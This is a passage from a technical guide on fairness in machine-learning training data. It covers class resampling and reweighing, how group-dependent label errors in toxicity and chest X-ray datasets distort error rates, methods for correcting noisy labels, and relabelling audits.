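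### Whether stronger models need it

Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE on 110 datasets with six kinds of model. It did better than no resampling in 83.5% of cases on a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% on the AUC, which doesn't. So SMOTE mostly had the effect of moving the threshold. For the two strongest kinds of model, tuning the threshold without resampling did better than SMOTE even on the threshold-based measure, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE.

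They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a recent tabular foundation model, on 38 prediction tasks. SMOTE made it worse on every measure. The median AUC fell by 0.017 and the Brier score rose by 0.012. Precision-recall AUC, which reflects how many of the cases flagged are truly positive, fell by 0.032. Without resampling, the model ranked people better than a random forest or gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees. Each model ran with only one configuration, but the result gives developers little reason to resample by default for a model of this kind. The comparison measured overall performance, so it doesn't show how resampling affects separate groups.

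### Why balancing the classes can widen group gaps

Balancing the classes gives more weight to the people in the rare class. In the Adult census data, 24% of people are high earners. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) reports that women are 14% of the high earners and 40% of the low earners. About 31% of men and 10% of women are therefore high earners, a difference of 21 percentage points.

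Now suppose that developers keep 100 low earners for every 100 high earners. The high earners include 86 men and 14 women, and the low earners include 60 men and 40 women. In the balanced data, 86 of 146 men (59%) are high earners, compared with 14 of 54 women (26%). The difference has grown to 33 percentage points. Women's share of the training data has also fallen, from 34% to 27%.

Other datasets show the same problem. In *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023), Wang, Saxena and colleagues balanced records of a bank's marketing calls by repeating positive cases. Only 15% of the 11,788 positives this added came from the disadvantaged group. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) derives a condition under which balancing the labels makes group sizes less equal. In its example, a quarter of people are positive, and one group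 contains all of the positives and a third of the negatives. The two groups are the same size before balancing, but afterwards the group with the positives is twice as large as the other.

Whether the groups have moved further apart depends partly on the measure. In the Adult data, the difference in positive rates grows, but the women's rate also rises from 32% to 44% of the men's rate. *Utilizing data sampling techniques on algorithmic fairness for customer churn prediction* reports the same disagreement between the two measures for models that predict which customers will leave a company. After random oversampling, the difference in positive rates from a random forest grew from 3.5 to 4.7 points, while the ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.91, closer to equality.

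Chakraborty and colleagues tested four balancing methods on the Adult dataset with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The last three columns compare men and women. The average odds difference is the mean of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so differences in opposite directions cancel.

| Training data | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Difference in miss rates | Difference in positive rates | Average odds difference |
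|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 58% | 7% | 24 points | 21 points | 12 points |
| Undersampling | 26% | 23% | 36 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Random oversampling | 26% | 24% | 34 points | 35 points | 8 points |
| SMOTE | 30% | 25% | 37 points | 33 points | 17 points |
| SMOTE within clusters | 27% | 24% | 35 points | 36 points | 8 points |

They conclude that all four methods damage fairness. The differences in miss rates and positive rates rose under all four, but the average odds difference fell under three, and their summary does not mention this decrease.

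However, those falls are hard to reconcile with the other columns. With undersampling, a 36-point difference in miss rates and an average odds figure of 9 points would require women's false alarm rate to be at least 18 points higher than men's. Men and women would then get positive answers about equally often, but the table shows a difference of 37 points. The average odds figures may contain a mistake.

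SMOTE's effect also depends on the kind of model. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a random forest, SMOTE barely changed the difference in miss rates, from 17 to 16 points. With a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin, SMOTE increased the difference from 24 to 52 points.

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022) also tested SMOTE on Adult in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*. With logistic regression, SMOTE raised the average odds difference between men and women from 20 to 32 points. The whole increase came from false alarms, where the gap rose from 7 to 38 points, while the gap in miss rates fell from 32 to 27. Chakraborty and colleagues found that SMOTE widened the miss-rate gap on the same dataset with the same kind of model, so the effect on misses seems to depend on details of the data preparation.

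The blood-marker example shows how one gap can grow while the other shrinks. The table gives the error rates at a threshold of one half.

| Training data | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | False alarm rate in A | False alarm rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 38% | 68% | 5% | 1% |
| Classes balanced overall | 10% | 31% | 24% | 7% |
| Classes balanced within each group | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

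Overall, 12.5% of patients have this illness, so balancing the classes is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 50% to 12.5%. The gap in miss rates shrinks from 30 to 21 percentage points because the model now catches most ill patients in both groups. The gap in false alarms grows from 4 to 17 points because many more healthy patients in A have a risk above 12.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a clinic worries more about misses or unnecessary biopsies.

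Balancing can also help on both counts. On a German credit dataset, Dablain and colleagues found that SMOTE halved the average odds difference for a support vector machine, from 11 to 5 points. Women made up 36% of the rare class (people with bad credit) and 29% of the common class, so balancing gave them slightly more weight. On the COMPAS data, where women are a smaller share of the rare class than of the common one, the difference rose slightly. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but comparing a group's share of each class takes little effort and gives some warning.

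### Less worrying results from health care

Intharah and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies that compared models with and without oversampling. Of 14 studies that measured calibration, 9 found it worse after oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results. Of 5 studies that compared a disparity between groups, 4 found a smaller disparity after oversampling and 1 had mixed results.

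The results on disparities may be compatible with those from Adult, although they seem to conflict. Health researchers often care most about missed illness, and in the blood-marker example the gap in misses narrows. Some of the studies may also have oversampled particular groups as well as the rare outcome. There are only five studies, and AI agents screened each search result just once, from its title and abstract. Intharah and colleagues consider the effect on fairness unsettled and note that miscalibration that differs by group could work against any improvement.

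*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* describes oversampling the rare outcome only within a chosen group. This reduced a measure of relative disparity in detecting the rare outcome by 15% to 24% in predictions of hospital deaths and cancer survival. Blanzeisky and Cunningham had less success using SMOTE to create synthetic examples only of admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group. This did little to correct underestimation in their fictional data, though it helped on two real datasets. Copying admitted applicants from the favoured group and changing the copies' group membership worked better, but without tuning it sometimes produced more than three times as many positive predictions as there were actual positives.

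### Balancing groups and classes together

Developers can also balance all four combinations of group and class. In the Adult dataset, Dablain and colleagues count 1,769 high-earning women, 9,918 high-earning men, 14,423 low-earning women and 22,732 low-earning men. Giving each combination the same total weight means counting a high-earning woman almost 13 times as much as a low-earning man.

A milder method called reweighing gives each record the weight

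w(g, y) = P(G = g) P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

This leaves the overall sizes of the groups and classes unchanged but removes the link between them, so after weighting, 24% of both men and women are high earners. A high-earning woman then counts only about twice as much as a low-earning man. *FairBalance* (2021) proves that a model can have equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates across groups only if the weighted class proportions are the same in every group. Reweighing meets this condition. *FairBalance* also gives the classes equal total weight within each group, which guarantees an average odds difference of zero, but only on the training data.

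Experiments mostly favour joint balancing over balancing the classes alone. Dablain and colleagues created artificial records until both classes had the same number of men and the same number of women. On the Adult dataset, with a support vector machine, this reduced the average odds difference from 19 points to 2 and raised balanced accuracy from 71% to 79%. Reweighing reduced the difference to 6 points, while ordinary SMOTE increased it to 31. With logistic regression, reweighing gave a slightly smaller average odds difference than joint balancing.

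Chakraborty and colleagues developed a similar method, Fair-SMOTE. With logistic regression on Adult, the difference in miss rates between men and women fell from 24 points to 2, and the difference in positive rates fell from 21 to 3. But the false alarm rate rose from 7% to 25%, and accuracy fell from 83% to 73%. Fair-SMOTE also deletes training records if a model's prediction for them changes when the recorded sex is switched, so these figures don't isolate the effect of balancing.

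Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that dropping or reweighting records to balance classes and groups improved accuracy in the worst-off group as much as more elaborate methods did. Knowing people's groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022), however, reports that fairness improved as the training data approached joint balance of classes and groups, then worsened substantially as the former minorities became majorities.

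In the blood-marker example, balancing the classes within each group makes all four error rates equal, at 16%, by treating people with the same risk differently. Balancing multiplies the odds of illness by 4 in A and by 19 in B, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 31% in A and 68% in B. A threshold of 50% on these scores is equivalent to a threshold on true risk of 20% in A and 5% in B.

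Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to separate thresholds therefore also applies to joint balancing. A clinic might accept joint balancing to catch more illness in group B, but it should make that choice knowingly. If the developers later recalibrate the scores within each group and apply one threshold to everyone, the original gaps will return.

### When the combinations are too small

Joint balancing depends on having enough people in every combination. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) describes the method as highly sensitive to the size of the smallest combinations when the classes are also unequal. If a few high-earning women are each counted 13 times, the model can learn their individual peculiarities.

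In *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues avoided part of this problem by balancing the groups but not the outcome. They predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. The training data contained 17,883 stays, 12% of which ended in death. They trained a neural network on all of these stays, then retrained only its final layers on a smaller set with equal numbers of patients from each of the 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

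False alarms fell in most groups. Among patients with Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers older people, the median false alarm rate fell from about 31% to 23%. For patients with Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, it fell from 23% to 18%. The model still detected around 80% or more of deaths in each insurance group. Retraining narrowed the gap in false alarms between the Medicare and Medicaid groups without using the outcome to select patients. But Al Noman and colleagues didn't test the same procedure with the outcome balanced as well, so the study can't show which kind of balancing works better.

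Joint balancing would probably have been difficult with a dataset of this size. In the test data, at least one of the 30 combinations had only one death. The training data were about four times as large, so the smallest combination there may have had only a few deaths. If it had four, undersampling all 60 combinations of group and outcome to four stays each would leave 240 of the 17,883 stays.

The study also tested a reweighted model, which had almost no false alarms but missed between 55% and 85% of deaths in the typical ethnic group. Its AUC was still high, so a threshold of 0.5 was too strict for its scores. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of the missed deaths but produced more false alarms.

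Average results by ethnicity hid wide differences within ethnic groups. The retrained model missed 6% of deaths among Black women with Medicare and 60% among Black women with insurance other than Medicare or Medicaid. But the second figure is based on five deaths, three of which the model missed, and its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

### An order of work

The evidence supports first training the strongest model available on the original data, without resampling, and choosing a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for well-calibrated scores is 10%, whatever the illness rate.

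Next, the developers should check each group's miss rate, false alarm rate and calibration at that threshold before they correct anything. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* describes a procedure for clinical models that follows this order.

If the model still misses too many ill patients, the developers can adjust the threshold on validation records or try class weights. If the gap between groups remains, they can try reweighing, which changes the data less than full joint balancing. Weights can distort the scores too, so the developers have to check calibration after each change.

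Resampling is worth trying only if these simpler methods are not enough. The developers should first decide which measure it has to improve. They should also tabulate each group's share of each class before and after resampling, as in the Adult example. If balancing the classes would reduce the weight of a group that already has few positives, they should balance the classes within each group or not at all.

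Developers have to split the data before resampling, and resample only the training part. When they test a model on several splits, they have to resample again for each one. Otherwise, copies of a test patient, or artificial patients based on one, can end up in the training data and make the model seem better than it is. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applied studies make this mistake, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. More than 20 studies of premature birth had reported nearly perfect predictions, but the predictions were much less accurate when other researchers split the data before oversampling.

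The same mistake can hide a gap between groups. If developers balanced Adult by repeating each high-earning woman's record 13 times before splitting the data, nearly every high-earning woman in the test set would have an exact copy in the training set. A flexible model could memorise these records and correctly classify nearly all the high-earning women in the test set, while still missing high-earning women whose records were not in the training set.

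After resampling, the developers should recalibrate the model on records with the original proportions and repeat the checks for each group, including the choice of threshold. They should keep the resampled model only if it beats the original model after the original's threshold has also been tuned. If neither model finds enough of the ill patients in group B, the clinic may need records from more ill patients in that group, because copies and interpolations add no new information about how the illness appears there.

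## Checking the labels for errors that differ by group

More records from ill patients in group B help only if the clinic recorded those patients as ill. Label noise, meaning labels that differ from the facts they should record, arises when a doctor overlooks an illness, a clerk enters the wrong code or a program misreads a report. A poor target, such as cost or arrest, is a separate problem, because it would distort a model's predictions even if every entry were correct.

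*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) cites an estimate that an average of 3.4% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 patients would have 340 wrong labels, more than the 200 ill patients in group B. How much harm these errors do depends on which patients' labels are wrong.

### How wrong labels move the threshold

Let a be the chance that a truly positive person gets a negative label, and b the chance that a truly negative person gets a positive one. There are four kinds of label noise, which differ in what these two chances depend on:

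- Uniform noise: a and b are equal, and the same for everyone. A clerk who occasionally presses the wrong key produces noise of this kind.
- Class-dependent noise: a and b differ from each other but not between people. Hurried doctors may overlook 10% of illnesses and almost never diagnose one that isn't there.
- Group-dependent noise: a or b differs by group, as when doctors overlook an illness more often in women.
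- Instance-dependent noise: a and b vary with the individual case. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to misread than a clear one.

These kinds of noise can overlap. If patients in group B have blurry X-rays more often, noise that depends only on the image will still differ by group.

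The earlier formula for a group's recorded base rate also applies to people who share the same features. If their true probability of being positive is p, then

observed probability = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

A model trained on these labels learns the observed probability. If a and b are both 10%, a true risk of 80% becomes 74%, a true risk of 20% becomes 26%, and a true risk of 50% stays at 50%. The noise moves scores towards 50%, but none crosses it. With enough data, equal flip rates therefore don't change which patients are flagged at a threshold of 50%, but they can at other thresholds. If the clinic flags everyone with a score of at least 10%, the same noise makes it flag every patient, because no observed probability is below 10%.

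Suppose instead that doctors record 30% of ill patients in B as healthy and make no other mistakes. The observed probability in B is then 0.7p, which exceeds one half only when the true risk is above 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Patients in A, whose labels are accurate, still need a risk of only 50%. For a threshold t on the scores, the effective threshold on true risk is

effective threshold = (t − b) / (1 − a − b)

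At a threshold of 10%, the same noise raises B's effective threshold to 14%, a smaller shift in percentage points.

The effective threshold rises for B alone only if the model can infer who belongs to B. If it can't, and B makes up a fifth of the patients with any given features, the observed probability is 0.94p for everyone and the effective threshold rises to 53% in both groups.

### Measured and true error rates

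Wrong labels also distort the test of the finished model, because developers usually take the test records from the same source as the training records. Suppose doctors overlooked 60 of the 200 ill patients in group B. The clinic's records for the group then list 140 patients as ill and 1,860 as healthy. For three models, the table compares the results an audit would measure in group B with the true results.

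| Model | Measured miss rate | True miss rate | Measured false alarm rate | True false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records exactly | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Is always right | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Original model, if doctors overlooked patients at random | 40% | 40% | 12% | 10% |

The first model's 60 misses don't appear in the audit, and the 60 overlooked patients the second model finds count as false alarms. Measured accuracy is 100% for the first model and 97% for the second, so developers comparing them would choose the model that misses 30% of B's illnesses.

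A model can reproduce the records exactly only if the features distinguish the overlooked patients from other ill patients, for example by showing milder symptoms. If doctors overlooked patients at random, the 140 recorded cases are a random sample of all 200, and the measured miss rate is right on average. Only the false alarm rate is wrong, because the original model correctly flags 36 of the 60 overlooked patients and the audit counts those 36 as false alarms.

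Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive a formula for recovering the true miss rate:

true miss rate = (1 − a) × measured miss rate + a × (1 − measured false alarm rate)

For the model that reproduces the records, this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, the correct 30%. But the derivation assumes that the model's answers are related to the truth only through the recorded labels. That assumption fails for the model that is always right, and the formula gives it a miss rate of 29% instead of 0%. An auditor who knows a and b therefore can't calculate the true miss rate without also knowing which patients the doctors overlooked.

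### Toxicity labels and dialect

Websites use models to find abusive posts, and those models often learn from labels by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of tweets labelled this way in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). One had about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35).

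A model trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. For a model trained on the second collection, the false alarm rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. Yet the first model was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94%) than on the others (88%), probably because crowdworkers had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive.

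These false alarm rates depend on the crowdworkers' labels being correct. If the workers were too quick to label tweets in the dialect offensive, many harmless tweets that the model flagged don't count as false alarms, and the true rate is probably above 46%. Sap and colleagues also applied the first model to tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race. The average predicted probability of being offensive was 20% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This comparison doesn't depend on test labels, but it relies on the assumption that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average.

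To find out whether the labels were at fault, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Separate groups of workers rated the tweets under three conditions, and each tweet received five ratings per condition. Workers who saw only the text marked tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

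The labels therefore depend partly on what annotators know about the author. The experiment can't show which ratings are correct, so it doesn't give a flip rate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a later study by Sap and others found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

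Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compares the ratings that 19 models from nine organisations gave to texts in African American and standard American English. All 19 rated the African American texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, with average differences of 0.77 and 0.69. Eighteen rated the texts as more toxic, but by only 0.09 on average. These results are differences between dialects, not errors against a known truth, but the paper points out that linguistics gives no reason to rate a dialect lower for professional tone or education. Since all the models' ratings differed in the same direction on these two questions, a developer who took the majority answer from several of them would probably get the same bias.

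### Missed illness in chest X-rays

In medicine, a wrong label can come from the doctor or from the program that turns the doctor's report into a label. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and together, for *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). The combined set had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The researchers measured the miss rate, which is how often a model predicted "no finding" (no sign of disease) for patients whose labels showed disease.

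In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections with data on race and insurance, miss rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. They were often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. One of the others showed a similar pattern by age and sex. In the third, men and patients over 80 had the highest miss rates, though it included few people over 80 and came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

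Groups with more missed diagnoses generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone would raise both kinds of error, so the models must be selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy. They acknowledge that the labels may contain the same bias, since doctors are known to underdiagnose some of these groups.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that this design can't distinguish a biased model from biased data. They first argue that base rates differed between groups. In one collection, 7–9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14–21% of women under 40. With a single threshold, a group where disease is rarer will tend to have more misses and fewer false alarms even if every label is right, as in the blood-marker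 example.

Their second point is that biased test labels can make a comparison between groups misleading. If doctors underdiagnose a group, a model that has learned to do the same may show no gap, while a fair model will show one. Assuming the test labels are accurate doesn't solve this. The training labels came from the same source, so they would be accurate too, and the model would have no biased labels to learn from. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022) is a second critique, and the journal published a reply to both.

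The objection is sound, but the results still rule out the possibility that the models were right and only the labels were wrong. In that case, the underdiagnosed groups should have had extra false alarms, as with the always-right model in the table. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in those groups. Different base rates could produce that pattern, and so could models that had learned a higher effective threshold from underdiagnosed patients.

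In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist re-read 1,200 reports from MIMIC-CXR that a program had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% of the labels were right. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was worst for patients over 80. This suggests that the program was not the main source of the gaps by sex and ethnicity. However, the radiologist saw only the written reports, so could not detect any illness that the original doctor had overlooked.

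Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluates a model that learned from images paired with text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's miss rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more misses again had fewer false alarms, so the same two explanations remain possible.

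### When equal measured error rates do harm

A developer who finds a gap in error rates may train a new model under a fairness constraint, which requires the groups' error rates to be equal or nearly equal. The constraint applies to error rates measured against the labels, so if the labels are wrong, it can make the true error rates less equal.

Suppose the clinic's model has a true miss rate of 20% and a true false alarm rate of 10% in both groups. This time, doctors in B overlook no ill patients but record 10% of healthy patients as ill, which adds 180 false cases to the 200 real ones. The model flags 160 of the real cases and 18 of the false ones, so its measured miss rate in B is 202 out of 380, or 53%. In A, where the labels are accurate, the measured rate is 20%, so the audit shows a gap of 33 points even though the true miss rates are equal.

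To bring the measured rate in B down to 20%, the model would have to flag 304 of the 380 patients. Even if it caught all 200 real cases, it would have to flag 104 of the 180 healthy people, a false alarm rate of 58%. Alternatively, it could miss 53% of ill patients in A. A model trained under the constraint would probably do some of both.

Wang and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If two groups are identical except that one has labels flipped equally often in both directions, a model with equal measured miss rates can't distinguish positives from negatives at all, even in the group with accurate labels. They tested this on the Adult census data by flipping 30% of women's labels at random and leaving men's alone. Requiring equal measured miss rates reduced accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%. (The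 accuracy figures imply that "positive" here means a low income, so these were high earners whom the model called low earners.)

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes a case where the constraint helps. The paper assumes that the best possible rule for each group calls the same share of people positive and makes random errors at the same rate η, so the two groups have equal base rates. Some positives in group B then get negative labels at random, but no negatives get positive labels. The model may use a different rule for each group.

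Take η = 20% and suppose 40% of B's positives lose their label. Among people in B whom the best rule calls positive, 80% are truly positive, but only 48% have a positive label. Unconstrained training will therefore call everyone in B negative. Under a constraint of equal miss rates, a model that did so would also have to call everyone in A negative, which would cause many errors in the larger group. If r is B's share of the data, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the best rule, with unlimited data, is

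(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2a) − η] > 0

With r = 20%, the left-hand side is 0.47, so the constraint works. The constraint works for any a below 1 if B makes up at most a quarter of the data and η is below one third.

The two results are consistent because the label errors run in different directions. Blum and Stangl assume that the recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones, so the measured miss rate is correct and equalising it is safe. In Wang and colleagues' data, the recorded positives include people who are truly negative, which makes the measured miss rate wrong. For a similar reason, Blum and Stangl find that also requiring equal false alarm rates makes it impossible to recover the always-right model. That model has a measured false alarm rate of 3% in B and 0% in A, so the stricter rule would exclude it.

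Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models. The extended result requires the most accurate model in the class to be fair and robust, and the size of the label errors to stay within certain limits. A clinic can't easily verify the first condition without accurate labels. The assumption of random errors is also doubtful in medicine, because doctors are more likely to overlook mild or unusual cases. The measured miss rate is then too low in the group whose illness doctors overlook more often, so equalising the measured rates will leave a gap in the true rates.

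### Corrections and their assumptions

If developers know a and b for each group, the simplest correction is to move each group's score threshold from t to (1 − a − b)t + b. If 30% of B's cases are lost, the threshold for B falls from 0.50 to 0.35, because a score of 0.35 in B corresponds to a true risk of 50%.

Zhu and colleagues use this relationship to repair training labels. They estimate the flip rates from a small sample that experts have checked, and learn the observed probabilities from the large noisy dataset. They relabel the records that are clearly above or below the corrected threshold, and either send the uncertain ones to experts or give them provisional labels. Their method works when flip rates vary from case to case, as long as a + b stays below 1 for every case. It isn't designed for group differences, but a developer could estimate the rates within each group.

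Wang and colleagues instead correct the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L₁ be the usual penalty for a model's answer if the person is positive and L₀ the penalty if the person is negative. The corrected penalties are

recorded positive: [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b)

recorded negative: [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b)

In group B, with a = 0.3 and b = 0, each of the 140 recorded cases counts as about 1.43 ill patients and −0.43 healthy ones. The weighted totals are 200 ill patients and 1,800 healthy ones, which are the true numbers. The correction works only if the flip rates are constant within each group and class. If doctors overlooked mainly mild cases, it would add weight to severe ones.

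A second method, group-weighted peer loss, requires only the value of 1 − a − b for each group. It subtracts a penalty calculated from randomly mismatched records, so that a model can't score better just by matching how common each label is, and then divides the result by 1 − a − b. The method is exact only if half of each group is positive. Otherwise, the developers must estimate the base rate or tune how much to subtract.

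Developers rarely know the flip rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them with a method called confident learning. They first train a model on the noisy labels to score how likely each person is to be ill. They count a person recorded as healthy as probably ill if their score is at least the average for people recorded as ill in the same group, and they use the corresponding rule to find people recorded as ill who are probably healthy. This assumes that the model's predictions differ from the wrong labels. If the model has learned to give low scores to the same patients whose illness doctors missed, the method will not detect those errors.

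In tests on five datasets, Wang and colleagues flipped between 10% and 55% of the labels, depending on the group, class and dataset. On Adult, a model trained with a fairness constraint but no correction had a gap of 8.4 percentage points between men and women, measured as the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. The corrected loss reduced the gap to 1.5 points, and peer loss reduced it to 1.2. When the flip rates were estimated rather than known, the gaps were similar, but the corrected-loss model's accuracy was 76% instead of 81%, no better than without correction.

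The corrections can also widen the gap between groups. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the corrected loss increased it from 2.7 to 11.8 points. When Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the original Adult labels, without adding noise, the corrected loss increased the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy from 84% to 77%. Peer loss increased the gap to 3.8 points and lowered accuracy to 81%. Developers should therefore have evidence of group-dependent noise before they correct for it.

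Reweighting is another option. Blum and Stangl increase the weight of B's recorded positives until the ratio of positives to negatives matches that in A. In the clinic, each of the 140 recorded cases would count 1.48 times. This lowers B's effective threshold from 71% to 58%, but not to 50%. That is enough in their model, where the best rule is equally reliable for everyone, but in the clinic patients with a true risk between 50% and 58% would still get the wrong answer. Jiang and Nachum propose a more elaborate version that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the trained model meets a chosen fairness criterion. Both approaches assume that accurate labels would show the equality that the developers impose.

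Some methods change the labels themselves. According to Sulaiman and Roy, Fair-OBNC adapts an existing procedure for correcting noisy labels so that it also makes the groups' rates of positive labels more equal. Their method, GFLC, combines a model's confidence in each label with the labels of people who have similar features, and also favours changes that equalise the positive rates. They report that GFLC balances predictive performance and equal positive rates better than Fair-OBNC does, especially when the labels are very noisy.

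Adjusting labels to equalize positive rates across groups can introduce errors if the true rates differ. In the blood-marker example, the illness is rarer in group B, so this method would make accurate labels wrong. It suits cases where outside evidence shows that the true rates are equal, such as when surveys find the same rate of drug use in groups with very different arrest rates.

### Combining several annotators

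When several people label each item, developers usually take the majority answer. This cancels out individual mistakes but reinforces shared ones. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a harmless tweet in African American English offensive, and a 20% chance for other harmless tweets. If five annotators vote independently, the majority will call 68% of the first kind offensive and 6% of the second, which widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 62.

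*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in general. If all annotators lean the same way, the paper's upper limit on the gap in positive labels grows with the square root of the number of annotators. The majority label still approaches the truth as the crowd grows if enough annotators are reliable. In the worst case, where the other annotators are always wrong, more than 56% of the crowd must be reliable if reliable annotators are right 90% of the time, and more than 83% if they are right only 60% of the time.

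A weighted vote can do better by giving accurate annotators more influence, but it requires knowing each annotator's accuracy for each group. Singer and colleagues also propose FairCrowd, which adjusts the combined labels until the groups' rates of positive labels differ by no more than a chosen amount. They chose this criterion partly because it doesn't require true labels. Without them, though, the method can't distinguish annotators' bias from a real difference between groups.

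### Relabelling a random sample in each group

All these corrections depend on facts that developers can't get from the noisy labels, so they need to check the labels directly. They should draw a random sample from each group and have experts or annotators relabel it using better evidence than the original labels were based on. For an illness, this might mean examining the X-ray instead of the written report, or giving untested patients a blood test.

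A simple random sample is inefficient when the outcome is rare. Among 300 patients from B, only about 30 would be ill, and about 9 of those would have the wrong label. It is better to sample separately from the recorded positives and the recorded negatives. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of recorded positives and negatives in the group, and q₁ and q₀ the shares of each that turn out to be truly positive. Then

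a = N₀q₀ / (N₀q₀ + N₁q₁)

b = N₁(1 − q₁) / [N₁(1 − q₁) + N₀(1 − q₀)]

Suppose the clinic rechecks all 140 recorded cases in B and confirms them, then rechecks 300 of the 1,860 patients recorded as healthy and finds that 10 are ill. Then q₀ is only 3.3%, but this implies about 62 overlooked patients in the whole group, so a is 31%. The 95% interval for a is roughly 19% to 44%. The clinic can narrow this interval by rechecking more of the recorded-healthy patients with high scores, provided it weights the results to represent the whole group. It also has to recheck labels in A, because a high flip rate in B widens the gap only if the rate in A is lower.

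At least two people should label each item independently, without seeing the original label or the model's score. The developers should keep each annotator's answer and compare agreement rates across groups. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed on 76% of tweets when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because annotators can share a prejudice. For language data, the annotators should include people who speak the dialect. The developers can also repeat part of Sap and colleagues' experiment by telling some annotators the dialect and not others.

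Developers can also check labels against an outcome that nobody has to judge, such as death. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compares a model's scores for "no finding" with deaths in hospital. Patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often than other patients with the same score. This could mean that their labels understate illness, but differences in treatment or other diseases could also explain it.

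If the flip rates are clearly higher in one group, the developers should first try to correct the labels themselves, for example by having doctors review that group's uncertain cases. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy for underdiagnosis, and perhaps the only one. If the clinic can't afford to relabel all its training records, it can use the estimated flip rates to correct the loss or the threshold, and repeat the correction at both ends of each rate's interval to see whether the result holds. Either way, it should keep some of the relabelled patients out of training and use them to measure the final model's miss rate in each group.

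## Filling in missing values

Accurate labels don't help much if the features beside them are missing. A clinic's records have gaps wherever a doctor did not order a test, a patient skipped a question or a clerk lost a form, and most kinds of model can't use an incomplete record. Developers therefore either drop such records or fill the gaps by imputation, which means replacing a missing value with an estimate. (Outcomes and group membership can be missing too, but they cause different problems.)

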